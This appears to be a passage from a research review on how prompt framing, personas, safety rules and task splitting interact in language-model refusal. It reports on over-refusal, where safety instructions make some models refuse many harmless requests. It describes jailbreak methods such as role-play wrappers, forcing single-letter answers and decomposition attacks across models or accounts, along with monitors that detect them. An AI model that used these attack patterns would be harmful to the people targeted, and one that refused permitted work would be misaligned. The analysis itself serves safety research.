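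Interactions of this kind also appear in agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact, which determines whether a proposed action is safe. For example, the rules may permit sending a file to a particular recipient in one situation but not in the other. The study measures sensitivity to that fact rather than refusal. The score is the rate at which the model takes the proposed action when it is safe minus the rate when it is unsafe, so a model that ignores the fact scores zero.

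The prompts varied in their framing and in the choice they offered. The framing either presented the step as a checkpoint, where the model only records a decision, or let the task continue naturally. The choice was either binary (take the action or stop) or open, with other actions also allowed. The interaction is the effect of a binary choice under checkpoint framing minus its effect under natural framing.

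| Model | Checkpoint, binary | Checkpoint, open | Natural, binary | Natural, open | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | +12.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | +28.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | +18.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | +13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | −24.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | +16.1 |

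The 95% intervals for all six interactions exclude zero. Five interactions are positive and one is strongly negative, so a correction estimated on one model could worsen predictions for another. In four models, the binary choice raises sensitivity under checkpoint framing and lowers it under natural framing. If both effects are real, no order-preserving rescaling of the sensitivity score can remove the interaction. In MiniMax, a gain of about 8 points under one framing and a loss of about 8 under the other average to −0.4.

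Sensitivity is the effect of the safety fact on how often the model takes the action, so an interaction between framing and choice in sensitivity is a three-way contrast in that rate. *SameFact* is therefore a second source of large three-way contrasts in safety behavior, although one of its factors is a fact about the situation rather than an instruction.

It is less clear which part of the framing matters, because the experiment doesn't separate the three statements in the checkpoint version: that the answer is only a decision, that no tool will run, and that there will be no further turn. The effect of the open choice is also puzzling, because permission to choose a different action seems to change the models' behavior even though they chose one in only 111 of 43,200 responses.

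### Why a sequence of formats can't reveal an interaction

The answers a prompt offers also affect refusal. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 300 harmful questions to 14 models in seven formats. The first format is an open question. Later ones add a set of answers, all harmful, then an instruction to choose one, then demands for elaboration. Averaged over the models, the share of responses with actionable harmful content was about 5% for the open question and peaked at just over 50%. In the last format, it was 32% in Chinese and 44% in English.

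This is strong evidence that the format of a request changes how models respond, but it can't show whether the components interact. A sequence that adds one component and then a second never tests the second alone, so the rise at the second step could be the effect that component has by itself, or it could depend entirely on the first.

In the role-play experiment, the measured effect of the scenario can depend heavily on the order in which the parts of the prompt are added. All six orders from the plain request to the full wrapper raise harmful compliance by the same total, 66 points averaged across three models. The scenario adds 5 points if it comes first, 39 if it follows only the response instructions, and 29 if it comes last, so a study that tested only one order could report any of these numbers as the scenario's effect.

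Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the sequence doesn't isolate a single cause, and they ran additional tests. In one of the formats, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 31.0% of the Chinese questions. Removing the request for an explanation barely changed this rate (30.0%), while removing the answer options reduced it to 8.7%. The rate for the open question was 1.0%. The effects of the options and the remaining instructions would be additive only if the options without those instructions led to harmful answers 23.3% of the time. In four models, replacing the harmful options with harmless ones reduced the rate of seriously harmful answers from 27–71% to at most 2%, so the multiple-choice format alone doesn't produce the effect.

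The definition of a harmful answer also changes along the sequence. An answer to an open question must provide harmful help to count, but once the prompt includes options, preferring or justifying one of them is enough. The stricter measure, which requires actionable content, reduces this problem, but a model can still take some of that content from the options in the prompt.

### The instruction to answer with a letter

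In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating two parts of a multiple-choice prompt: a role sentence that presents the item as a multiple-choice question, and a format instruction that asks for a single letter. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

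One study tested Llama on questions it usually refused in open-ended form. When the prompt contained only the question and its answer options, the probability that the answer began with a typical refusal word was about 0.5. It was 0.34 to 0.52 with the role sentence added, and about 0.05 with both the role sentence and the format instruction. The study attributes the reduction in refusal to the format instruction. That is plausible, but no prompt contained the format instruction without the role sentence. The drop of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore the instruction's effect when the role sentence is present, and the interaction between the two can't be calculated from these data.

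The measure also makes a large effect more likely. In open-ended answers, the first word is a reliable sign of whether Llama is refusing. The word chosen to mark refusal opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other answers. But an instruction to reply with one letter directly changes the first word, whatever the model would have said next. Letting the model continue after the letter could show whether it sometimes goes on to object.

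Epifantsev and colleagues' internal results partly agree with those on role-play. In Llama, the internal state just before the answer was about three times less aligned with a direction associated with refusal in the multiple-choice version than in the open-ended one. When they disabled the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that most strongly favored the answer letters, the probability of a refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The rise was specific to those heads but small, and it didn't occur in Qwen3-8B.

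### From small open models to frontier models

Results from small open models may not hold for the most capable ones. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested both kinds on the same questions. When they added an explicit option to refuse, the rate of harmful answers fell from 34% to 1% in GPT-4o, from 66% to 1% in Qwen3-Max and from 97% to 7% in DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 70% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. The role-play researchers did their most detailed work on model internals in Llama-3.1-8B, which was also the only model where disabling attention heads restored refusal in the forced-letter experiment.

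Models also differ in their starting rates. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to at most 6% of the human-written questions in every format. An interaction of 35 points is hard to produce when rates stay this close to zero, even if a model's log-odds shift as much as Llama's. These low rates depend on the questions, since both models did far worse on other question sets. Longer reasoning isn't an obvious remedy. When Chowdhury and colleagues turned on Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode, harmful compliance with fully wrapped AdvBench requests fell only from 97% to 92%.

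*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that most safety benchmark results in developers' model cards come from questions put directly to the bare model. Gringras tested six leading models from February 2026 both directly and inside scaffolds, the software that manages a model's work on a task. One scaffold, which split each question among several copies of the model, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19 on questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This scaffold also changed the answer format, because it removed the answer options from most of the copies' prompts.

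A smaller experiment properly crossed answer format with scaffolding, using a scaffold that passed along the whole question. Out of 1,100 answers per condition, 772 were correct or safe in multiple-choice form, both with and without the scaffold. In open-ended form, 843 were correct or safe without it and 837 with it. The interaction was therefore −6 answers, or about half a percentage point, so the two effects were almost additive in the pooled data. Pooling may hide larger interactions, because the open-ended form raised scores on sycophancy questions by 20 points and lowered scores on general knowledge questions by 9. None of the questions tested refusal of harmful requests.

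More recent proprietary models do show interactions in a related behavior. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asked models to decide whether to look at safety evidence before launching a system. Looking was either free or costly, and some prompts said that finding a problem would create a duty to fix it, which could delay or cancel the launch. When looking was costly, mentioning this duty raised the rate of looking from 33% to 55% in GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% in Claude Opus 4.8. When looking was free, mentioning the duty made no difference in either model.

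The interactions are +22 and +24 points, but a ceiling could produce both. When evidence was free and no duty was mentioned, every model looked at it 100% of the time, so mentioning a duty could not raise the rate. For OpenAI's o3, the duty cut the rate to 40% when looking was free, and the cost alone cut it to 18%. Adding the two effects gives an expected rate of −42%, which is below the floor of 0%. Tafveez also used only 50 scenarios and chose some of them because earlier results had varied with the presentation. Repeating the test with a small cost instead of none would start each model between the two limits and show whether the interaction remains.

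## Safety rules combined with personas and with each other

Operators often respond to a safety problem by adding another sentence to the system prompt. If the effects of safety text were additive, each sentence would increase refusals of harmful requests by a fixed amount, whatever persona or other rules the prompt contained. The few experiments on this question suggest that the first piece of safety text can have a large effect and the second a much smaller one, and that models may also start refusing harmless requests.

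### Principles and rules in the same prompt

A small experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety tested all eight combinations of three styles of safety prompt. The styles were a minimal prompt of a few sentences, a list of eight principles, and thirty lines of explicit rules. The experiment used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each: a version of DeepSeek-R1 with little safety training, and RealSafe-R1, which had more. Each run included 200 requests that a model should refuse and 200 harmless ones that look risky, with three runs per combination.

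Every safety prompt greatly raised DeepSeek's refusal of harmful requests, and some brought it within 5% of RealSafe's rate. DeepSeek refused more with the principles and rules together than with the principles alone, but less than with the rules alone. Adding the principles therefore raised refusal a lot when the prompt was empty but lowered it when the rules were present, which is a negative interaction.

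A ceiling effect could explain most of this, because the principles can't add much if the rules alone already bring refusal near its maximum. But a ceiling can't make refusal fall, so a real drop would be an interaction on any scale. The experimenter saw no meaningful difference between principles and rules, however, and the drop may be due to chance. With 600 answers per combination and refusal near 90%, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The result is decent evidence that the two texts' effects weren't additive, but weak evidence that one text undermined the other.

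The results on harmless requests are weaker evidence about interactions. RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the 50 hardest, which left almost no room for any prompt to raise the rate. DeepSeek with a safety prompt refused about half as many, but with 50 requests and three runs, a two-way contrast has a standard error of about 8 percentage points when rates are near 50%. The minimal prompt made DeepSeek refuse more harmless requests, and combinations that included it also tended to have higher refusal rates. The prompt did not have this effect on GPT-4o.

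### A stricter rule and a scripted refusal

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested whether 32 model configurations follow a system prompt's rule when the user asks them to break it. They wrote each rule at three levels of strictness. The lowest level states the rule. The middle level adds reinforcing clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The strictest level also tells the model exactly how to word its refusal. The table shows pass rates on 99 scenarios that all three levels share.

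| Model | Plain rule | Reinforced rule | Reinforced rule and scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 60.9% | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

The strictest level also changes what counts as a pass, so its results don't establish that too much safety text backfires. The model must both keep the original rule and produce the scripted refusal. The last column therefore counts only answers that meet both constraints, while the other columns test only one. If models kept the rule as often as at the middle level and used the script in 91% of those answers, the average would be 85% with no additional violations of the rule.

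The last column sets a minimum for compliance with the original rule, because a case passes only if the model kept that rule. Qwen 3 kept it in at least 82% of cases, so the additional text reduced its violations. DeepSeek V3.1's compliance could be anywhere from 41% to 100%. McCauley and colleagues also caution that the average decline doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. Scoring the two requirements separately would show whether they did.

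The gain from 78.3% to 93.2% is better evidence that adding text helps, because the pass criterion stays the same. But no prompt combines the plain rule with the scripted refusal, so the results can't show whether the reinforcing clauses and the script interact. Most of the rules also have little to do with safety. They ban a word, restrict the language of the answer or limit which tools the model may call, and the requests that conflict with them are mostly harmless in themselves.

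A second part of the benchmark does test safety text in combination with another factor. The conflicting instruction comes from a document or web page that the model reads through a tool. The researchers presented this instruction in four ways, and the system prompt gave no warning, a brief warning or a detailed one about trusting such content. Average pass rates for the easiest and hardest presentations differed by 14.8 points without a warning and by 7.9 points with the detailed one. The detailed warning therefore helped about 7 points more with the hardest presentation than with the easiest. Some of this difference may arise because some models already passed nearly every test with the easiest presentation and had little room to improve.

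The average hides large differences in how much the warning helped each model. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both passed about 31% of these tests without a warning, but with the detailed warning Grok passed 89% and Nova 35%. Because the two models started from the same rate and ended so far apart, the warning's effect differs between them on any scale.

### One safety instruction in five models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked models for help with protein design at three levels of biological risk. A supplementary test gave five models 36 of these requests, 12 from each level, under each of four framings. The first had no system prompt. The second gave the model a researcher persona and asked it to use judgment about risks. The third vouched for the user as a researcher. The fourth told the model to refuse risky requests and to refuse when in doubt. Each rate below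 comes from 180 answers.

| Model | No system prompt | Cautious researcher persona | User vouched for | Told to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

The same safety instruction raised the refusal rate by 87 percentage points in Nova Pro and did not change it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of Nova's refusals must have been of harmless requests. Even if Nova refused all 24 requests in the two riskier groups every time, those would account for only 120 of its 156 refusals. The other 36 must have come from the 60 answers to harmless requests, so Nova refused at least 60% of them. Without a system prompt, it refused none. The instruction told the model to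 refuse when in doubt, which partly explains these refusals, but an operator who looked only at the overall refusal rate would mistake them for a large gain in safety.

Weidener and colleagues call the Claude models stable because their refusal rates vary by at most 6.7 points. That figure pools all three risk levels, and both models refused every request in the two riskier groups under every framing. All the variation comes from the harmless third of the requests. On those, Sonnet's refusal rate was 42% with no system prompt and 62% with a prompt that vouched for the user, while Opus's went from 83% to 100%. The instruction to refuse left Sonnet's rate at 42%.

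These differences rest on 12 harmless requests with five answers each, so they are only suggestive. It is also unclear how much they reflect the model itself, because most of the Claude refusals were marked as filtered by Anthropic's service. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of a separate filter that is largely unaffected by the system prompt. For the other three models, one of the three judge models wrongly labeled many full answers as non-responses, so the researchers left that category out of the refusal rates.

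The test varied one framing at a time, so it estimates each framing's effect within each model but not how instructions interact. The cautious researcher framing is the most relevant here because it combines a persona with a safety rule, but no prompt contained either one without the other. Its effect of about 3 points in the two Claude models could come from a small effect of each part or from two larger effects that mostly cancel out.

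### Personas and refusal of harmless tasks

The role-play personas in the previous section lowered refusal of harmful requests, but personas can also raise refusal of harmless ones. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how a person of a given gender, race, religion or disability status would label a text. They used 15 personas, nine wordings and three tasks. Average refusal was 1.4% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% for rating politeness and 14.7% for rating offensiveness.

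They ranked the sources of refusal with a sensitivity index. For each level of a factor, such as each of the 15 personas, it takes the gap between the refusal rate at that level and the overall rate p. For a yes-or-no outcome, the index is

average |rate at one level − p| / (2p(1 − p))

The choice of model had the highest index, followed by task, persona and wording. But the index uses only rates averaged over all the other factors, so opposite effects in different models cancel out and a low-ranked factor may still matter. The accompanying logistic regression also has no interaction terms, so it assumes that each persona shifts the log-odds of refusal equally in every model and task.

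The paper's figures show that the personas with the highest refusal rates differ between models. In the older Llama models, they were Black and White personas, at 48% and 41%. Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender personas, at about 15% to 16%. A regression without interactions can't capture this difference because it predicts the same order of personas in every model.

Wording, which came last in the ranking, also matters a great deal in combination with a persona. Three of the nine wordings let the model answer freely, and the other six asked only for a label. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.3% of prompts with a persona and none without one. When the prompt combined a persona with one of the three free wordings, it refused 52%. Those wordings made up a third of the prompts, so they account for practically all of the 17.3%. The persona therefore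 raised refusal by 52 points when the model could answer freely and by about zero when it had to give only a label. The same calculation for Gemma-2-9B gives 40 points and about zero.

The interactions between persona and answer format are thus about −52 and −40 points. They are consistent with the earlier forced-letter experiment, where requiring a single-letter answer also suppressed refusal. The size of these interactions in log-odds is unknown because three of the four rates in each contrast are close to zero.

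For Llama2-13B, the arithmetic gives the opposite pattern, with 74% refusal for the free wordings and about 94% for the other six. Yet Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues name it among the models that refuse more when they can answer freely, so one of the published figures may be wrong. They collected about two million answers, with personas and wordings combined at random, and these data could resolve the discrepancy and provide proper estimates of the interactions.

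### Hidden instructions that don't fit the persona

An operator's prompt may also contain an instruction that the user never sees. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (Shi, Tifft and Xing, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals such an instruction. The 2 × 2 experiment varied whether the hidden instruction was harmful or harmless and whether it fitted the model's expert persona or clashed with it. A second model read only the reasoning and scored its suspicion of a hidden instruction from 0 to 100. The score therefore measures what a monitor can detect, which may differ from what the model tells the user.

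| Hidden instruction | Qwen3-14B | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, fits the persona | 50.5 | 47.9 |
| Harmless, clashes | 71.3 | 76.5 |
| Harmful, fits the persona | 68.0 | 77.7 |
| Harmful, clashes | 79.0 | 85.5 |

Harm and conflict with the persona each raise suspicion, but together they raise it by less than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is −9.8 points in Qwen3-14B and −20.8 in GLM-5.1. If the effects were additive, GLM-5.1 would score 106, which is above the top of the scale, so the ceiling accounts for at least 6 of the 21 points. GLM-5.1's scores also deserve less weight because the monitor flagged 65% of its reasoning when there was no hidden instruction, compared with 5% for Qwen3-14B.

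The strength of each factor varied across cells. Independent judges rated the harmful instructions at 72 out of 100 for harm when they clashed with the persona but 23 when they fitted it. The clash was also stronger for harmful instructions. If suspicion had risen in proportion to these ratings, the combination of harm and clash would have exceeded the additive baseline. It fell short instead, so the uneven ratings don't explain the negative interaction.

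Shi and colleagues put ratings of harm and of fit with the persona into a regression and found that fit predicts suspicion, while harm has no significant effect of its own. Across the four cells, however, average harm and average fit have a correlation of about −0.95, which makes their effects hard to separate and weakens this conclusion. The researchers describe the regression as support for their account, not a definitive identification. It also has no interaction term, although the interaction contrast can be calculated from the four cell averages.

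### Safety rules among many ordinary instructions

Most operators place safety rules in a long list of other instructions, which none of these experiments tests. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) come closer. They took system prompts from two public collections of custom assistants and found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt. They then added between 1 and 20 guardrails to the prompt of a real text-adventure game. A model passed only if it followed every guardrail as the user's messages triggered them in turn. The pass rates of all five models approached zero as the number of guardrails grew.

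In this work, though, a guardrail is any instruction that an answer can objectively pass or fail, including a rule to answer only in English. The guardrails in the stress test require certain text under certain conditions. The result is another joint success rate, so much of the fall could come from multiplying the individual success rates, without any interaction between guardrails. The published curve starts at a single guardrail, which gives an average isolated rate. Raising that rate to the twentieth power would roughly estimate the joint rate expected without interaction for the longest prompts, which have twenty guardrails.

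They also wrote 239 tests for more realistic prompts, many of which ask the assistant to do something its prompt forbids. GPT-4o passed 65% and o3-mini 83%. These rates are for rules that resemble an operator's real restrictions and appear alongside other instructions. The tests don't include a version of the prompt with only the tested rule, so the results can't show how much the surrounding instructions matter.

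Other work covers related problems. According to Kutomanov, the AgentIF benchmark uses long prompts from real agent applications, with conditional rules as well as rules about form and content. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests guard models, which decide whether a conversation violates a written safety policy. It starts with individual rules, some of which are distractors, and then adds dependencies between rules. Recognizing a violation in someone else's conversation is a different task from obeying the rule while answering. Eliav's 160-rule lists, the longest described earlier, concern only the wording and form of a harmless essay.

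A direct test would keep one safety rule fixed, add 0, 5, 10 or 20 ordinary instructions, and measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests at each count. Such tests seem to be rare, and possibly none has been published. The assumption that adding instructions weakens compliance with safety rules, as it does with format rules, is therefore an extrapolation.

The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Training or a separate filter may enforce some refusals regardless of the prompt, as the Claude results suggest, and a long list of instructions might barely affect those refusals. Neither enforces a pharmacy's ban on stating doses, since a general-purpose model would often state a dose when asked. Nova Pro's refusals depended almost entirely on one instruction, and nobody has tested how well that instruction works when it is the fifteenth of twenty.

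## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

In the role-play experiments, combining instructions changed how the model answered. When someone instead splits a harmful task into harmless requests, the harm comes from having all the answers together. The model may answer each request correctly, and give the same answer it would if the person never made the others.

### Harm that requires every part

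Suppose a harmful outcome requires three pieces of information, A, B and C, and each piece is harmless and useful to ordinary people. Let each letter equal 1 if a person has obtained that piece and 0 if not. The harm is then the logical AND of the three:

H = A × B × C

| Pieces obtained | Combinations | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Any one | 3 | 0 |
| Any two | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

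Every two-way contrast is zero when the third piece is absent, and the three-way contrast is 1. Testing each piece and every pair would give six harmless results. Three pieces that stay harmless even when all three are combined would give the same six results, so no analysis of those tests can distinguish the two cases.

The same argument applies to n parts: the harm is 0 for 2ⁿ − 1 of the combinations and 1 for the combination that contains every part. A task with seven parts has 128 combinations, 127 of them harmless, and tests that combine at most six parts will find no harm. The interaction order is n, and no rescaling can lower it, because each part has no effect without the others and any additive scale would therefore predict no effect for all of them together. Here the zero effects hold by definition, so they don't need to be shown by experiment.

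The model's answers, by contrast, may show no interaction. If it answers each of the three requests 95% of the time, independently of the others, the person gets all three answers 86% of the time, as the product baseline predicts. Because the probabilities multiply, a defender can also prevent the harm by reliably withholding any one necessary part.

Real tasks are rarely this strict. A person may find one part in a library and need only the remaining requests to complete the task. Two of three parts may already be worrying, or the wording of one request may hint at its purpose. In each case, a test of fewer requests could reveal a problem, so the strict AND is the hardest case to test.

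### Capable models and compliant models

An adversary can send the parts of a harmful task to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, study an adversary who queries several models one after another. The adversary chooses each model and prompt using all the earlier answers, and succeeds if any output meets a harmful goal. They call a model safe for a harmful task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself, which is what developers usually test.

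Each pair combines a highly capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that complies but often lacks the skill to carry them out. The capable model receives only harmless requests, and the weaker one does the rest. This differs from the case of A, B and C because one part of the task is openly harmful. Success depends instead on combining one model's capability with the other's compliance.

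The table shows success rates for two of the tasks: writing code with a deliberate security flaw and writing scripts for hacking. For each model alone, it gives the higher of the success rates from asking directly and from splitting the task but using the same model throughout.

| Task and weaker model | Weaker model alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
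| Flawed code, Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code, Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts, Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Hacking scripts, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

The Llama result is the clearest because splitting the task with a single model achieved almost nothing, so the gain of 39 points comes from combining the two models. The gains for Mixtral on flawed code and Mistral on scripts are small enough that they could be due to chance. Mistral and Mixtral were also not reliably safe to begin with, since they wrote flawed code about a quarter of the time without help.

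Jones and colleagues found similar gains in two other areas. Two image models used together produced usable explicit images in 14% to 54% of attempts, depending on the type of scene, while either model alone did so in at most 12%. In a simulation of political manipulation, combining models improved success by 5 points when the target was one user and by 33 points when the same messages had to work on two.

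GPT-4 judged the code, the scripts and the simulated users, and a model wrote the coding tasks, so the exact rates are only partly reliable. The models tested are also old. Success generally rose with the strength of either model in the pair, so there is some reason to expect higher rates today, but the paper's results don't show how much higher.

### Should a model refuse a harmless part?

The capable model correctly answered a harmless question, and nobody should expect it to refuse one, even though its answer can contribute to a harmful task.

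Answering each request is reasonable when it is considered alone, because other people want the same answers for ordinary reasons. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 91 forbidden programming tasks that together require 365 separate pieces of functionality. They also assembled 11,393 benign requests for those same pieces, or about 31 for each. A model that refused to provide the pieces would mostly be refusing legitimate users.

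If a model should answer each request on its own, its answers are not evidence that the whole set is safe. A model can deserve full marks on a refusal test that scores requests one at a time, but that score doesn't measure what someone could do with all the answers. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without producing a harmful output, and that developers should test models in combination with others that are already available. This leaves open whether anyone can see the whole set of requests.

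### All the pieces in one prompt

Sometimes the model itself has to connect the pieces of a harmful request. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models, using 100 requests from AdvBench. In three conditions, the prompt contained the full request only as two, three or four incomplete pieces. In the control condition, the prompt stated the request outright. The final question was neutral and the same in all four conditions. The pieces appeared either alone or scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from old books.

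The outcome was a safety rate, the share of answers that a judge model scored below 5, the top score for fulfilling the harmful request. This measure is more lenient than a refusal rate, because an answer with some prohibited content could score 4 and count as safe.

| Added text | Purpose stated | Purpose inferred | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 55.6% | 44.4 (40.4–48.4) |
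| 16,000 tokens | 95.9% | 43.2% | 52.6 (49.2–56.0) |
| 64,000 tokens | 94.5% | 41.9% | 52.6 (49.2–56.1) |

The large gap between stated and inferred purposes is the best-supported result. It also appeared when three of the models received all 520 AdvBench requests and when two received requests from HarmBench. Most of the drop in the safety rate occurs when a task is split into only two pieces. Without added text, the rate was 60% with two pieces and 52% with four.

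Fu and colleagues also say that long contexts widen the gap, but this depends on the scale. The unsafe share rises from 0.1% to 5.5% when the purpose is stated and from 44% to 58% when the model must infer it. The gap therefore widens in percentage points but shrinks in log-odds, from about 6.7 to 3.2. The log-odds of a rate as close to zero as 0.1% are very uncertain, but the direction of the change is clear.

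It depends on the model too. The inferred rates below average the three conditions with pieces.

| Model | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |

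GPT-oss-120b looked safer than GPT-5.2 in short prompts but far less safe in long ones, and Qwen became safer as the prompt grew. A safety test with short prompts would rank these models inaccurately for long documents.

When three of the models received harmless objectives split in the same way, they reconstructed 95% to 100% in every condition with pieces, so an inability to connect the pieces doesn't explain the failures. Many models seem not to have identified the task they reconstructed as harmful. At low reasoning effort, 73% of GPT-oss-20b's answers to the 16,000-token prompts followed reasoning that never identified the purpose as harmful. At high effort this fell to 13%, and the safety rate rose from 7% to 76%.

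These prompts only approximate a strict AND, in which every piece is harmless on its own. In 54% of the splits, at least one piece contained a hint of harm, so the models had more warning than they would in the strict case. The final question also required the models to combine information already in the prompt, so complying may have given the user less new help than answering a plain harmful question would.

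### A safety prompt and its side effects

Fu and colleagues then added a system prompt telling three models to consider the harmful implications of what they reconstruct. They also measured how often the models completely refused 100 harmless but sensitive questions, each asked at three context lengths.

| Model | Safety rate, without and with the prompt | Refusal of harmless questions, without and with |
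|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

In percentage points, GPT-4.1 gained about twice as much as the other two models. In log-odds, the gains were fairly similar, at 2.7 for GPT-oss-20b, 2.5 for GPT-4.1 and 3.3 for GPT-5.2. We would expect this pattern if the instruction shifted a single underlying tendency by a roughly constant amount, but three models are too few to establish that it does.

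The side effects follow a different pattern. GPT-5.2 refused about 40 of the 300 harmless questions with the prompt and 7 without it. GPT-4.1 refused 5 with it and 10 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model still gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the split requests, so it may have reacted less to anything sensitive.

Extra safety training had a much larger drawback. It raised a small reasoning model's safety rate on split requests from 34% to 82% in one version and 55% in another, but refusals of harmless questions rose from under 2% to 41% and 36%, respectively.

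### Judging requests cumulatively

If the pieces of a harmful task arrive in separate requests, a safety instruction about the current prompt doesn't help, because each prompt is harmless on its own. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that nobody can detect this kind of misuse from individual prompts, and that defenders have to keep a record of requests and judge them together. They usually do this with a monitor, a second system that reads the traffic and flags or blocks what looks harmful.

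The easiest case is a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a split task much as above, as one whose requests imply the harm together but not individually. The benchmark includes 582 simulated transcripts of an agent completing such tasks and 583 harmless counterparts. The paper's best type of monitor, which evaluates the agent's actions, reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning it gave a random harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one about 95% of the time.

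The monitors' timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues count a first flag as timely only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, a window with a median length of 10 messages. A flag before then interrupts work that is still harmless, and one after it comes too late to undo harm such as data the agent has already sent. All 17 monitor setups did poorly by this standard on split tasks.

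They also allow the monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, a high rate for a real service. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor that flagged 10% of the harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful conversation.

The requests may also come from several accounts. In a case Anthropic reported in 2025, attackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic recognized the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to automate this. Their monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts and, when a group looks suspicious enough, has a language model examine the whole group. They used simulated attacks hidden in ordinary coding and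 web traffic to compare it with a monitor that checks one conversation at a time.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85% | 9.0% |
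| 100 | Across accounts | 85% | 4.3% |

Looking across accounts caught about 6 to 12 percentage points more attacks at similar false-alarm rates, or the same share of attacks with half the false alarms. In a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 benign conversations, the false-alarm rates in the last two rows mean about 2,450 and 1,170 wrongly blocked conversations. The monitor added almost no delay for 99% of requests. But both monitors did worse when benign traffic was heavier, and real services have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one.

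An attack counts as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. If the attack needs every part, denying one is enough to stop it, unless the attacker can get that part another way. Some attacks counted as caught may therefore still succeed, so the catch rates are an upper limit on the share of attacks actually stopped.

### Benign requests for the same parts

The false-alarm rates above come mostly from people doing unrelated work. Sun and colleagues focus on the harder cases, in which people want the same parts as the attacker. They consider a service that may have exact information about what each request provides but has none about who will combine the answers. Three strangers who each want one part are then indistinguishable from one attacker who uses three accounts.

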